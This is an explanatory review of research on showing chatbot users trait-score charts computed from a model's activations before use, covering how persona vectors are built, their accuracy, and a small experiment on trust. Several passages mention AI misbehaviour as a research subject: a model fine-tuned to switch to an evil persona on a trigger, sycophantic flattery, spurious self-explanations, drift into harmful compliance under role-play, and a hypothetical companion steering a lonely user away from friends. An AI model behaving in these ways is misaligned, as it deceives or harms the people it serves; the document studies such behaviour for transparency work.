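# Showing users what is inside an AI model before they use it: effects on trust, understanding and behaviour

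## What does it mean to show users a model's internals before they use it?

An interpretability disclosure is information that researchers or developers compute from an AI model's internal activity and show to the person using it. A pre-use disclosure is one that appears before the user's first message. These disclosures draw on mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies neural networks by examining the numbers they compute as well as the text they produce. Specialists have been the main users of the field's tools. In a few experiments since 2024, researchers have shown ordinary chatbot users simplified readings of a model's internal activity to test whether these affect how much people trust a chatbot, how well they understand it and what they do with it.

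In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built an interface at the MIT Media Lab that shows users a model's internals before they use it. They asked people to design a companion chatbot for emotional support through difficult times. Each person wrote at least 100 characters describing how the chatbot should behave. Some of them then pressed a button marked "Check Persona" and saw a circular chart before the chatbot had produced any text. The chart had a wedge for each of sixteen traits, arranged in opposing pairs such as empathetic and unempathetic. The longer the wedge, the more strongly the researchers' method predicted the trait. Desirable traits were in a green sector, potentially harmful ones in red and neutral ones in grey. Someone who had asked for a warm, supportive companion might see a long green wedge for "empathetic" and a shorter red one for "sycophantic",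 meaning inclined to agree and flatter at the expense of accuracy. The user could then start talking to the chatbot, or rewrite the description and generate a new chart.

The case for warning users at the design stage is that instructions have side effects. A request to "be supportive" may produce a chatbot that never challenges a harmful idea, and an "edgy" character may turn toxic. In the MIT Media Lab interview *Neural transparency and the future of AI design* (2026), Pataranutaporn compares the chart to a brain scan, but adds that AI has no human brain. He says his group chose the design stage because problems can still be prevented then.

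### System prompts, activations and trait directions

The description each participant wrote is a system prompt, the standing instructions that set a chatbot's role and manner before a conversation starts. Companies write the system prompt for most commercial chatbots and users seldom see it, but users of companion platforms often write their own.

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that one version of Meta's Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum". A language model then passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Each list has 5,120 entries in the model examined in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Just as two numbers fix a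 position on a map, 5,120 numbers fix a position in a space with 5,120 dimensions, which researchers call activation space.

When a model produces compassionate replies, its activations tend to lie in a different region of that space from when it produces cold ones. The line from the cold region to the compassionate one gives a direction for empathy. Researchers find this direction, called a trait vector, by comparing the model's activations under opposite instructions. A trait score measures how far the current activations lie along the vector, as latitude measures how far north a town is regardless of how far east. The MIT papers call the direction a "persona vector" or "behavioral vector" and the distance a "persona score" or "behavioral score". *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses the technique with an inventory of 53 traits, including humour, neuroticism and evil.

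Software can make a forecast before the first message because the model processes the system prompt before generating a reply. The activations at the end of the prompt are therefore available before the conversation starts, and the software can score them without running a test chat.

Lincroft and colleagues separate techniques that observe a model's internal state from techniques that alter it and measure what happens to the output. Observation can show that information is present in the activations, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention. Steering means shifting the activations along a chosen direction to change behaviour. A chart of trait scores involves no steering. PatchLens, a browser tool, lets people both observe and alter activations on short prompts. Lincroft and colleagues gave it to 32 non-experts, while another 29 used an existing teaching tool. PatchLens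 is designed to teach how a model arrives at its next word, so it is related to pre-use disclosure but does not test it.

### How this differs from other kinds of transparency

Developers already publish model cards, documents that set out a model's intended uses, test results and known weaknesses. A model card describes the model in general, so two people who build a strict tutor and a flirtatious companion on the same model would read the same card. Their trait charts would differ, because the activations depend on the system prompt. Karny and colleagues suggest that trait charts could become a "nutritional label" for chatbots. The comparison holds only in part, because editing the system prompt can change a chatbot's chart, whereas a packaged food's composition is fixed.

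Other explanations concern a single output and are shown after it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave some participants arguments that an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems were correct. DeepSeek R1 produced the answers, but a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments, so even a sound argument cannot be a record of what R1 computed.

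Users can also ask a chatbot why it answered as it did, or read its reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that many recent models generate before a final answer. Chen and colleagues consider asking futile, since language models often give convincing but spurious accounts of how they reached an output. Traces imitate the style of human thought, and *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues that people who mistake them for explanations may trust answers they should not.

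A trait score avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on what the model writes about itself, but it introduces others. Researchers choose the traits, write the examples that define them and decide which ones to colour red. A wrong score still looks like a measurement to the user.

### What a disclosure can be about, and when it can appear

The proposal to fit chatbots with instruments, like the gas gauges in cars and the thermometers in ovens, goes back to Viégas and Wattenberg's essay *The System Model and the User Model* (2023). They conjectured that two things inside a language model would matter most to its users. The "System Model" is their term for any internal feature that relates to the system's own overall behaviour, such as whether it is producing fiction or fact. The "User Model" is the network's representation of the person it is responding to.

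Viégas and Wattenberg's example of a User Model comes from Portuguese, where speakers usually have to choose a gender for the person they are addressing. ChatGPT used masculine forms with a woman who wanted help picking clothes for a formal event, then switched to feminine forms when she mentioned a dress. They called their argument tentative and untested, and they had run no user studies.

The MIT charts describe the model's own disposition, while the Harvard dashboard shows the model's picture of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A system prompt contains enough text to forecast the model's manner before use, but it normally contains nothing about the user. Every attribute on the Harvard dashboard starts at "unknown", and the picture of the user can therefore only build up during use.

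Disclosure during use can also track how a chatbot's behaviour drifts during a conversation, but it divides the user's attention between a chart and the replies. Disclosure after an output has a narrower use, which is to help the user decide whether to accept a particular answer. Only disclosure before use can inform a person's decision about whether to start using the chatbot.

"Before use" also covers two different situations. People who wrote the system prompt are checking their own design and can revise it, but people shown someone else's chatbot can only decide whether to use it.

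Three studies have tried interpretability disclosures on users directly:

- Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 19 people a dashboard that updated during the chat.
- Karny and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, had 80 people design a chatbot, with or without a chart before the first message.
- Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, assigned 246 people to no chart, a static display that the software computed once from the system prompt and showed from before the first message, or a dynamic display that started the same way and updated after every message.

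All three ran on open-weight models with between 3 and 13 billion parameters, because outsiders cannot read the activations of a closed commercial model.

A simpler way to forecast a chatbot's behaviour is to send it test messages and rate the replies. The MIT group avoided this because generating replies takes time and computing power whenever the user edits the prompt, and because ratings can capture only what is in the text. But none of the three studies included a group who saw a forecast made from test replies, so any effect they report could come from seeing a forecast, whatever its source.

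### What the experiments measure

The outcomes in this research are easy to confuse, because a person who likes a chart, understands it and acts on it would score well on all of them. The table lists each outcome with one way to measure it.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | What users say about the chatbot on a rating scale | A question whether the user trusts this model, given that models can be sycophantic or honest (Karny and colleagues, 2025) |
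| Reliance | Whether users act on what the system tells them | Accepting or rejecting an AI answer, with a cash bonus for judging correctly (Palod and colleagues) |
| Satisfaction | Whether users are pleased with the result | A rating from 1 to 7 of whether they arrived at the character they wanted (Karny and colleagues, 2025) |
| Accuracy of prediction | How close users' expectations come to the trait scores | Trait ratings before the chat, set against the scores (Karny and colleagues, 2026) |
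| Confidence in prediction | How well users believe they can predict | A question on how well they could foresee unintended behaviours (Karny and colleagues, 2025) |
| Changes in behaviour | What users do differently | Counts of prompt revisions and messages sent (Karny and colleagues, 2025) |

The 2026 MIT study measures accuracy as calibration error. Users rate six traits, their ratings are converted to a scale from −1 to 1, and the error is the square root of the average squared gap between ratings and trait scores. A user who is off by 0.5 on every trait has an error of 0.5, and a user who is exactly right on five traits but off by 1.2 on the sixth has almost the same error. Users give ratings before and after the chat, which separates predicting a chatbot's traits from judging them after observing it. Both sets of ratings are compared with the trait scores, so a low error means that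 the user agrees with the instrument that produced those scores.

Trust can rise without any gain in accuracy because people also base their trust on other things. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of reasoning, some of them flawed, and their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer. Higher trust was associated with fewer detected errors.

In one study, reasoning traces likewise led people to accept more AI answers without making them better at catching mistakes. Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates, who knew some science but could not solve the problems, and gave each of them eight AI answers to judge, half of them wrong. Participants who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the correct ones and, by arithmetic from the published figures, about 53% of the wrong ones. With reasoning traces, those shares were 76% and about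 55%. Overall accuracy rose from 54% to 60%, but only because participants accepted more of the correct answers. The paper's stronger claim, that traces increase "false trust", does not fit its numbers well. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and that share was highest, at 47%, among people who saw no explanation. Each group also had only 25 people, so small differences are weak evidence.

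How much people say they trust a model is also a poor guide to how much they rely on it. The 26 users of *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that links claims in AI answers about research papers to their evidence, reported trusting the model less than they did with a plain interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. Users' confidence can also be misplaced. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a 400-person experiment on ways to curb overreliance, in which participants in some conditions grew more confident after making poor decisions about when to rely on the advice.

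The remaining measures need care for simpler reasons. A person who enjoys agreement may be delighted with a sycophantic chatbot. Someone who doesn't revise a prompt may have ignored the chart, or may have read it correctly and liked the forecast. None of the three direct studies measured reliance, so their evidence on behaviour covers how people designed and talked to a chatbot, but not whether they followed its advice.

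Karny and colleagues end their 2025 paper by claiming that transparency can be valuable "not because it guarantees control, but because it supports informed consent". Informed consent is voluntary authorisation by a competent person who has been told, and has understood, what matters to the decision. Control is the ability to change what a system does as one intends. In the experiment behind *Steerable Chatbots* (2025), for example, people set the strength of a preference between −100 and 100, and the software steered the model to match.

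## How is the information computed, and how accurate is it?

To produce the charts in both MIT studies, the researchers first build a vector for each trait. Software then scores each new prompt against the same vectors. The method for building them comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, a different group from the Harvard team that made the dashboard. Other researchers have also used the method. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), for example, uses it to find a direction for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

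### Building a trait vector

The 2025 study covered eight traits: empathy, sociality, encouragement, humour, formality, sycophancy, toxicity and hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up). For each trait, Karny and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 write five pairs of system prompts, each pair made up of one prompt for the trait and one for its opposite. For empathy, for example, one prompt instructs the model to respond with compassion and genuine care, and the other instructs it to focus on facts and dismiss the person's emotional state. Claude also wrote 40 questions about situations meant to bring out the trait, such as how to support a close friend who has just lost a job.

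Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model that later ran the participants' chatbots, answered all 40 questions under each of the ten prompts, giving 400 replies per trait. The software stored the activations for each reply.

A model told to be cold may still write a warm reply, so the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, rate from 0 to 100 how strongly each reply expressed the trait. Of the replies to the trait-seeking prompts, they kept only those scoring above 50, and of the replies to the opposing prompts, only those scoring below 50. They used another company's model to reduce the risk of bias from Claude rating material it had helped to produce.

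The software averages the activations over all the tokens in each reply, then averages the results separately over the kept empathetic and unempathetic replies. Subtracting the unempathetic average from the empathetic one gives the trait vector for empathy. If a model had only two activations per token, and the averages were (3, 2) for empathetic replies and (−1, −1) for unempathetic ones, the trait vector would be (4, 3). Both groups of replies answer the same questions, so the subtraction should remove most of what relates to the topic.

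However, subtracting two averages gives a vector even when the two groups of replies barely differ. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compares behaviours that respond well to steering with behaviours that respond poorly. Along the line between the averages, activations from the two groups form separate clusters for the behaviours that respond well but overlap for those that respond poorly. When the clusters overlap, a reading in the middle could belong to either group. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), measures the separation with a standard index and reports that properties of this kind predict how reliably a vector steers.

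Harmful traits, for which a warning would matter most, are especially hard to capture because developers train models not to show them. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that traits at odds with safety training, such as self-interest, barely emerge even under strong steering. Karny and colleagues (2026) found that their first vectors for toxicity and sycophancy performed poorly, partly because the model refused to produce the traits and partly because the judge misclassified replies. They then generated five replies instead of one for each combination of prompt and question, or 2,000 per trait, and switched to the more capable GPT-4.1 as judge.

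### Scoring a prompt

To score a system prompt, the software runs it through the model and takes the activations from one layer at the last token. A language model processes text from left to right, so the activations at the last token can reflect everything before it. The 2026 system repeats this measurement after each user message, at the last token before the model starts its reply.

Call the final token's activations **a** and the trait vector **b**. The 2025 paper gives the score as

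s = **a**·**b** / ‖**b**‖

The dot product **a**·**b** multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. ‖**b**‖ is the length of the trait vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With **a** = (2, 1) and **b** = (4, 3), the dot product is 2×4 + 1×3 = 11 and the length is √(16 + 9) = 5. The score is 11/5 = 2.2, which is how far the activations extend in the empathy direction.

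The 2026 paper calls the trait vector **v** and divides by its length squared:

s = **a**·**v** / ‖**v**‖²

The same numbers now give 11/25 = 0.44, so the distance is 44% of the trait vector's length, which is the gap between the average empathetic and the average unempathetic reply. Karny and colleagues adopted this formula because trait vectors differ in length, which makes raw distances hard to compare. After giving its formula, the 2025 paper also mentions normalising its score by the vector's magnitude. If that means a second division, the two papers use the same formula.

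### From score to sunburst chart

Raw scores still vary in scale from trait to trait, so the researchers rescale them. In the 2025 study, Claude wrote system prompts meant to bring out each trait, or its opposite, as strongly as possible. The software divides every positive score by the highest score these prompts can produce, and every negative score by the absolute value of the lowest. If the highest score for empathy is 4.4, a score of 2.2 becomes 0.5 and the chart shows 50%. The choice of formula doesn't change the percentage, provided that the same prompts set the maximum. Under the 2026 formula, the two scores would be 0.88 and 0.44, which still gives 50%.

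The software then splits each trait into two labels. A rescaled score of 0.5 on empathy becomes 50% "empathetic" and 0% "unempathetic", while −0.3 becomes 0% "empathetic" and 30% "unempathetic". At most one label in each pair therefore has a wedge.

The researchers call the resulting circular chart a sunburst. They chose a circle over a list because people give more weight to items at the top of a list, and because the outline gives an overall impression, with spikes indicating strong traits and a smooth edge indicating a balanced character. Hovering over a wedge shows the trait's name, a short description, its category, its percentage and its opposite. The 2026 chart has twelve labels from six traits, and "romantic" is in the red sector with "toxic" and "sycophantic".

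The percentages are easy to misread. A 50% "sycophantic" wedge means that the prompt scored half as high as the most sycophantic prompt in the researchers' set, not that half the replies will flatter the user or that there is an even chance of flattery. Opposite labels also have separate scales. If the lowest attainable empathy score were −1.1, a raw score of −0.55 would fill half the "unempathetic" wedge, whereas the score that fills half the "empathetic" wedge is 2.2, four times as far from zero.

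Zero is a questionable dividing line because neither formula subtracts a baseline. Zero falls halfway between the two average replies only if their activations have equal length. In the two-number example, the average empathetic reply scores 3.6 under the first formula and the average unempathetic one scores −1.4, so the midpoint is 1.1. A prompt that scores 0.5 would be closer to the unempathetic average, but the chart would label it "empathetic". Scoring a neutral prompt would be a simple way to check how large this offset is for the real vectors.

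Users can also read more into the labels than the method measures. On both charts, the opposite of "sycophantic" is "honest". A long "honest" wedge indicates that the activations resemble those the model produced when instructed to be the opposite of sycophantic, but it is not evidence that the chatbot's statements will be true.

### Sensitivity to length and punctuation

In the 2025 study, Karny and colleagues found that shorter system prompts produced larger scores than longer ones with the same meaning. They suggested that averaging over more tokens adds noise. That explanation does not seem to fit, because they average over tokens only when building the vectors, and their formula scores a prompt from its final token alone. They also found that scores were stable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences. A score based on a single token may well be sensitive to whether that token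 is a full stop or a word in an unfinished phrase.

To address both problems, the study required participants to use proper grammar as well as meet the minimum length, and it set the scale with prompts of one to five sentences. These measures do not remove the effect of length, so someone who trims a wordy description without changing its meaning could still see the wedges grow and might conclude that the chatbot's character had changed.

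In the 2026 study, the researchers wrote the system prompts themselves and kept their test prompts to three sentences, partly so that length would not distort the scores. They also changed how they set the scale: they simulated twelve-turn conversations in ten random orders, used the most extreme scores from any point as the limits, and capped anything beyond them at 100%. This method suits a display that updates during a chat, since scores in a conversation can exceed those produced by the system prompt alone. Neither study tested the fragments, lists and pasted character sheets that people might enter on a real companion platform.

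### What the validation tested

To check their vectors, the researchers asked Claude for system prompts that would express a trait at a stated level, such as empathy at 3 out of 10. They then used R² to measure how closely the trait scores followed the requested levels. R² is the share of the variation in scores that a straight-line relationship with the requested level accounts for, and it ranges from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (every score exactly on the line).

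| | Karny and colleagues (2025) | Karny and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model scored | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Test prompts per trait | 25, at levels 1 to 5 | 100, at levels 1 to 10 |
| What the software scored | The system prompt alone | Each system prompt with 20 situation questions |
| Layer chosen | 20 | 11 |
| R², stronger traits | 0.73 to 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, humour and toxicity | At least 0.90 for empathy, sophistication, roboticness, romanticness, toxicity and sycophancy |
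| R², weaker traits | 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement; 0.34 for hallucination | None |

The 2025 accuracy figures vary widely by trait. Empathy scores were strongly related to the level of empathy that Claude had been asked for. For sycophancy, more than 40% of the variation in scores was unrelated to the requested level, as was about two thirds for hallucination. The chart drew all the wedges the same way, with no sign that some were much less reliable than others. Karny and colleagues attribute the weak hallucination result to the trait's complexity, since a model does not make things up on demand as readily as it adopts a formal tone. They add that refusals may have left fewer usable examples for safety-related traits.

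The 2026 figures are much better, but the studies differ in too many ways to say why. The later study used a larger model, a newer version of Claude to write the prompts, and a different set of traits that left out hallucination and encouragement. The researchers also rejected smaller models, including the Llama-3.2-3B used in their earlier study, because those models' conversational behaviour was too inconsistent for reliable analysis. The same problem affects the 2025 charts, because even a good reading of the system prompt is of limited use if the chatbot then behaves erratically.

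Both sets of figures are probably somewhat too high. In each study, the researchers used the same test prompts to pick the layer with the highest average R² and to calculate the R² they reported for that layer. In the 2026 study, half of the situation questions in the test also came from the set used to produce the vectors, and the researchers rebuilt the toxicity and sycophancy vectors after seeing poor validation results. New prompts, preferably written by people, would have been a stricter test.

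The regression also depends on Claude having written prompts that match the requested levels. For the 2026 study, one author and two other human-AI interaction researchers rated 60 of the 600 test prompts on the same ten-point scale. Their ratings differed from the requested levels by an average of 0.99 points (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.21). This is reasonable agreement for a judgement as subjective as how empathetic an instruction is.

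However, the raters read the instructions, and neither regression involves the replies the model went on to write. A high R² therefore shows that the score reflects how much of a trait a prompt asks for, but not whether the chatbot complies or whether a person talking to it would notice. This matters when researchers judge users' accuracy against the scores, as the 2026 study does.

Before that experiment, Karny and colleagues also tested whether scores change during a conversation. Claude wrote user messages designed to draw out each trait or its opposite, and the software compared the scores before and after. The average changes were all in the intended direction but varied widely in size. With an assistant persona, a message designed to elicit empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, on a scale from −1 to 1, while one designed to elicit sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06.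 Either the model did not become much more sycophantic or the vector did not detect the change, and only ratings of the replies could show which. Karny and colleagues describe the result as evidence that the scores are "steerable", although they altered only the text and not the activations.

### Do such readings match what a model does?

Research outside MIT gives some support for the link between activations and behaviour. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) examines a model fine-tuned (trained further) to adopt an evil persona when a trigger appears. The further the activations during a reply lay along the evil direction, the more strongly the reply expressed the trait. This is a favourable case because the training had produced a sharp switch between two characters. The activations were also measured during the reply itself, whereas a pre-use disclosure has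 to predict the behaviour before it begins.

Comparisons with human judgement are rarer. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares trait scores computed from fictional characters' dialogue with people's ratings of those characters. For Michael Corleone in *The Godfather*, scores and ratings on 195 traits correlated at 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was negative for 7% of the characters, because the scores depend on how a character talks, and some characters talk in ways that don't match who they are. Scores for a chatbot that speaks warmly while steering a lonely user away from friends could be wrong for the same reason. The MIT group hoped that activations would reveal dispositions that the text conceals, but this study suggests that a trait direction may mainly reflect the surface of the text.

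A single direction can also be too coarse. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) treats empathy as three separate mechanisms with a vector for each, and measures how much the vectors overlap in models from several developers. If empathy has several components, two chatbots with equal "empathetic" wedges could be empathetic in different ways.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a forecast, using larger models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. They computed a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis, that runs from role-played characters towards the model's normal helpful manner. They then gave a model one of 275 roles, asked it an unrelated question, and recorded where its activations lay on the axis as it answered. Next they asked one of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack, and counted how often the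 model complied.

The position on the axis had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the later rate of harmful answers, so it accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Harmful answers very rarely followed readings close to the normal assistant manner. Readings far from it were ambiguous, because "angel" and "demon" lay at a similar distance but the demon gave harmful answers more often. A chart with several traits might distinguish the two, but the MIT studies did not test whether their scores predict harmful answers.

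### Does a direction keep its meaning?

Researchers derive trait vectors from short exchanges under prompts they chose, so using the vectors elsewhere assumes that a direction means the same thing in a new setting. Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that assumption on Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They used a linear classifier, rather than a difference between averages, to find a direction that separates true from false answers to yes/no questions. The direction separated the answers cleanly when there was no earlier conversation. After a user announced "opposite day" and two examples of reversed answers followed, the false answers lay on the "factual" side.

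That reversal might only mean that the direction had tracked which answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new direction with opposite-day examples included, so that it would stay correct under that prompt. They then replayed two longer conversations, one about whether the model was conscious and one in which it talked about chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. Readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but readings for questions about the conversation's topic flipped, so that true answers registered as false. When two simulated copies of a model argued for and against their own consciousness, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, which led the researchers to connect the flips to the role the model is playing.

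They studied only factuality and ethics, in a small number of conversations, so the result does not carry over directly to empathy or formality. The flips were dramatic in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma and somewhat weaker in the 12-billion one, and the 4-billion one showed little change. The MIT models, at 3 and 8 billion parameters, may therefore be less affected. If the pattern holds more widely, the problem would be worse in the larger models people use every day, which a disclosure would have to cover.

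The role a model plays can change what a vector measures, even before a conversation starts. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes work on a "preference" vector that responds strongly to creative writing and weakly to phishing emails when the model is in its default assistant role. When the model plays an evil persona, the same vector responds strongly to phishing. So the vector tracks the preferences of whichever character the model is playing. Every custom system prompt sets up a character, so researchers comparing the charts of two chatbots need evidence that the trait vectors work the same way under both prompts.

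### Drift after the first message

A forecast that is right at the start can also become wrong as the conversation continues. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work in which Llama-2-70B moved significantly away from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. To find out which conversations cause such drift, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to fifteen turns per conversation. The tested models stayed near their normal assistant manner when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in philosophical discussions about AI and therapy-like conversations about emotional problems.

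The user's latest message strongly predicted where the model's next reply would lie on the axis, accounting for 53% to 77% of the variation, but it accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on what the user has just said. Practical questions and requests for edits kept the model in its usual role, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away from that role. Their models had no system prompt in these conversations, and a detailed one might keep a chatbot's character more stable. But the companions in the 2025 MIT study were meant for emotional support, one of the settings where Lu and colleagues saw the most drift, and the companions' charts were computed before the user had disclosed anything.

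## Does seeing it before the first message change trust, satisfaction or design choices?

Karny and colleagues tested the sunburst chart in a randomised experiment with 80 people. After talking to their chatbot, people who had seen the chart reported more trust in it than people who had not, but the evidence that the chart caused this difference is weak. Most of those who saw the chart said they would like to use it again, but they did not revise their prompts noticeably more often than the others.

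The study by Karny and colleagues appeared online in 2025 and in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on intelligent user interfaces. The main findings are the same in both abstracts, but the later one describes the method more modestly. In 2025 the researchers wrote that they "predict chatbot behaviors" from a system prompt, and in 2026 that they "quantify a chatbot's personality".

### How the experiment worked

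The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All were English speakers in the United States with a laptop or desktop computer. They were aged 20 to 69, with an average age of 42. There were 44 men and 36 women. The sample left out adolescents, the group for whom the researchers consider companion chatbots most risky.

In a session of about 30 minutes, each person chose an avatar and wrote a system prompt for a companion that would give emotional support. Before seeing any chart, they answered survey questions about how well they could predict unintended behaviours from their prompt and, separately, how well they could predict negative ones. They also said where they expected the chatbot to fall on each of the eight traits and whether they trusted the model they were about to talk to.

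The researchers randomly assigned people to a chart group or a control group. People in the chart group then pressed "Check Persona", read a pop-up explaining how to interpret the chart, and saw the forecast for their own prompt. People in the control group saw a panel that listed the traits with definitions and could go straight to the chat. The software also scored their prompts but didn't show them the results. The published averages are consistent with 42 people in the chart group and 38 in the control group.

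Everyone then had ten minutes to talk to the chatbot, with a timer on the screen. They could edit the system prompt at any point, but submitting a new one erased the conversation, and the chart group also had to generate a new chart. When the time ran out, both groups answered four questions on a scale from 1 to 7 and wrote comments. The chart group also answered two questions about the chart.

Giving the control group a panel of definitions made this a better comparison than a blank screen would have, because both groups read about the same traits. A difference between them is therefore unlikely to come from learning what "sycophantic" means. But the chart group also pressed a button, waited for a result and read an explanation, any of which might make a system seem more carefully built. A second control group that saw the same generic chart for every prompt would have shown whether the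 forecast itself mattered.

The study also cannot separate the chart's effect on trust from the conversation's. Participants rated their trust before seeing the chart and again after the chat, but not in between.

### Trust after the chat

The table gives the average results for the outcomes the researchers compared between groups. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the chart had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below .05.

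| Outcome | With chart | Without chart | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 5.13 | .042 |
| Arrived at the desired character (1 to 7) | 6.21 | 5.97 | .315 |
| Different system prompts written | 1.64 | 1.58 | .783 |
| Times the software scored a prompt | 1.79 | 1.61 | .451 |
| Messages exchanged | 8.19 | 9.13 | .452 |

Only the difference in trust is statistically significant. It is 0.47 points, a little under half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual ratings vary; Cohen's d = 0.46). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random member of the chart group would report more trust than a random member of the control group about 63% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, calculated here from the published figures, runs from about 0.02 to 0.91 points, so the data are compatible with both a negligible effect and a large one.

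Another problem is that the chart group seems to have had somewhat higher trust in the first survey, before anyone had seen a chart. Karny and colleagues do not report the averages from that survey, but the sign of their test statistic shows the direction. If the ratings varied as much before the chat as after it, the initial gap was about 0.3 points. This gap was not significant (p = .193), but the chart cannot have caused any of it. The change in trust from the first survey to the last did not differ significantly between the groups either (p = .437).

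The paper describes the two groups as starting with equivalent trust and following similar trajectories, but ending at different levels. These can't all be literally true, because groups that start level and change by the same amount also finish level. The contradiction comes from treating "not significantly different" as "the same". With 80 people, a moderate gap can easily fail to reach significance.

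This does not invalidate the comparison of final ratings, because the p-value of .042 already allows for the uneven groups that random assignment can produce. Comparing changes subtracts one imprecise rating from another, so a p-value of .437 is poor evidence that the chart had no effect. A better analysis would compare the final ratings while adjusting for each person's initial rating, but the paper reports only simple comparisons of averages for these questions. A rough reconstruction from its figures, again assuming that the ratings varied equally before and after, gives an adjusted difference of about 0.3 points, with a p-value of about .12. The result is sensitive to that assumption, so the raw data could give a different answer.

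The number of comparisons weakens the result further. The trust rating is one of ten questionnaire comparisons in the paper:

- three from before the chat, covering trust and the two kinds of confidence in prediction
- four from after it, covering the same three questions and satisfaction with the character
- three for the change in trust and in each kind of confidence

If the chart had no effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below .05 about 40% of the time. These tests overlap, so the real figure is probably lower, but it is still well above 5%.

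The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For ten tests the threshold drops from .05 to .005, and the p-value of .042 is far above that, so the result is not significant. Two less strict methods, Holm's and Benjamini and Hochberg's, lead to the same conclusion.

A correction for ten tests is arguably too strict. The three comparisons from the first survey only check whether the groups were similar, and the three comparisons of change use the same answers as the other tests. Correcting for only the four comparisons after the chat would give a threshold of .0125. The trust result misses that too, and would miss even the .025 threshold for two tests. It is significant only if trust was the study's one main outcome, chosen in advance, but the paper applies the .05 threshold to every test and presents trust alongside confidence,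 satisfaction and several measures of behaviour.

The experiment hints that a chart raises trust, but a larger study would need to confirm this. If the effect is real, its cause is unknown. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they could predict unintended behaviours in general (p = .525) or negative ones (p = .440). Karny and colleagues therefore suggest that the chart may have made people more comfortable or less uncertain about the system, but they did not measure either feeling.

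### Satisfaction with the chart and the chatbot

People in the chart group gave the chart an average of 5.98 out of 7 for helping them understand the chatbot's behaviour, and 6.05 for whether they would like to see it again. These ratings show that a sunburst chart with sixteen unfamiliar labels did not put ordinary users off.

The ratings show less about whether the information was useful. Only people who saw the chart could rate it, so we can't compare it with, for example, a written summary or an equally attractive chart showing the wrong numbers. The paper presents the second rating as a sign of lasting value "beyond novelty", but participants gave it within minutes of first using the chart, when novelty would be strongest.

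Satisfaction with the chatbot was high in both groups. When asked whether they had ended up with the character they wanted, people without the chart gave an average rating of 5.97 out of 7, which left little room for the chart to raise that score.

The written comments are more mixed than the ratings. One person in the control group felt that the chatbot had not followed the prompt closely and gave up editing after a few changes. In the chart group, one person found it eye-opening to learn how to adjust the character, while another found small adjustments difficult because changing the prompt altered the character completely. Karny and colleagues conclude that people who saw the chart reflected on their prompts in a more sophisticated way, but they support this with selected quotations and do not count how often each group made such remarks. At least one quotation does not fit the point it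 is meant to illustrate, because the participant was proud that the character spoke exactly as the prompt asked but did not mention the chart.

### Design choices

Karny and colleagues found no sign that the chart made people revise their designs more or revise them differently.

People in both groups wrote between one and two prompts on average, so they made only about 0.6 revisions each. Because anyone who revised made at least one revision, at least 36% of the chart group and at least 42% of the control group kept their first prompt throughout.

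To see whether people revised differently, the researchers compared how much each trait score changed between a person's first and last prompts. None of the changes differed significantly between the groups, including those for "sycophantic" and "hallucinatory". The change was zero for everyone who kept their first prompt, so the comparison depends on the minority or slim majority who edited anything. It also averages over people with different aims. If one person made a cold companion warmer and another toned down a gushing one, their changes in empathy would cancel out even if the chart had helped both. In the survey, people reported what they expected on each trait but not what they wanted, so the scores cannot show whether revisions brought a chatbot closer to what its designer intended.

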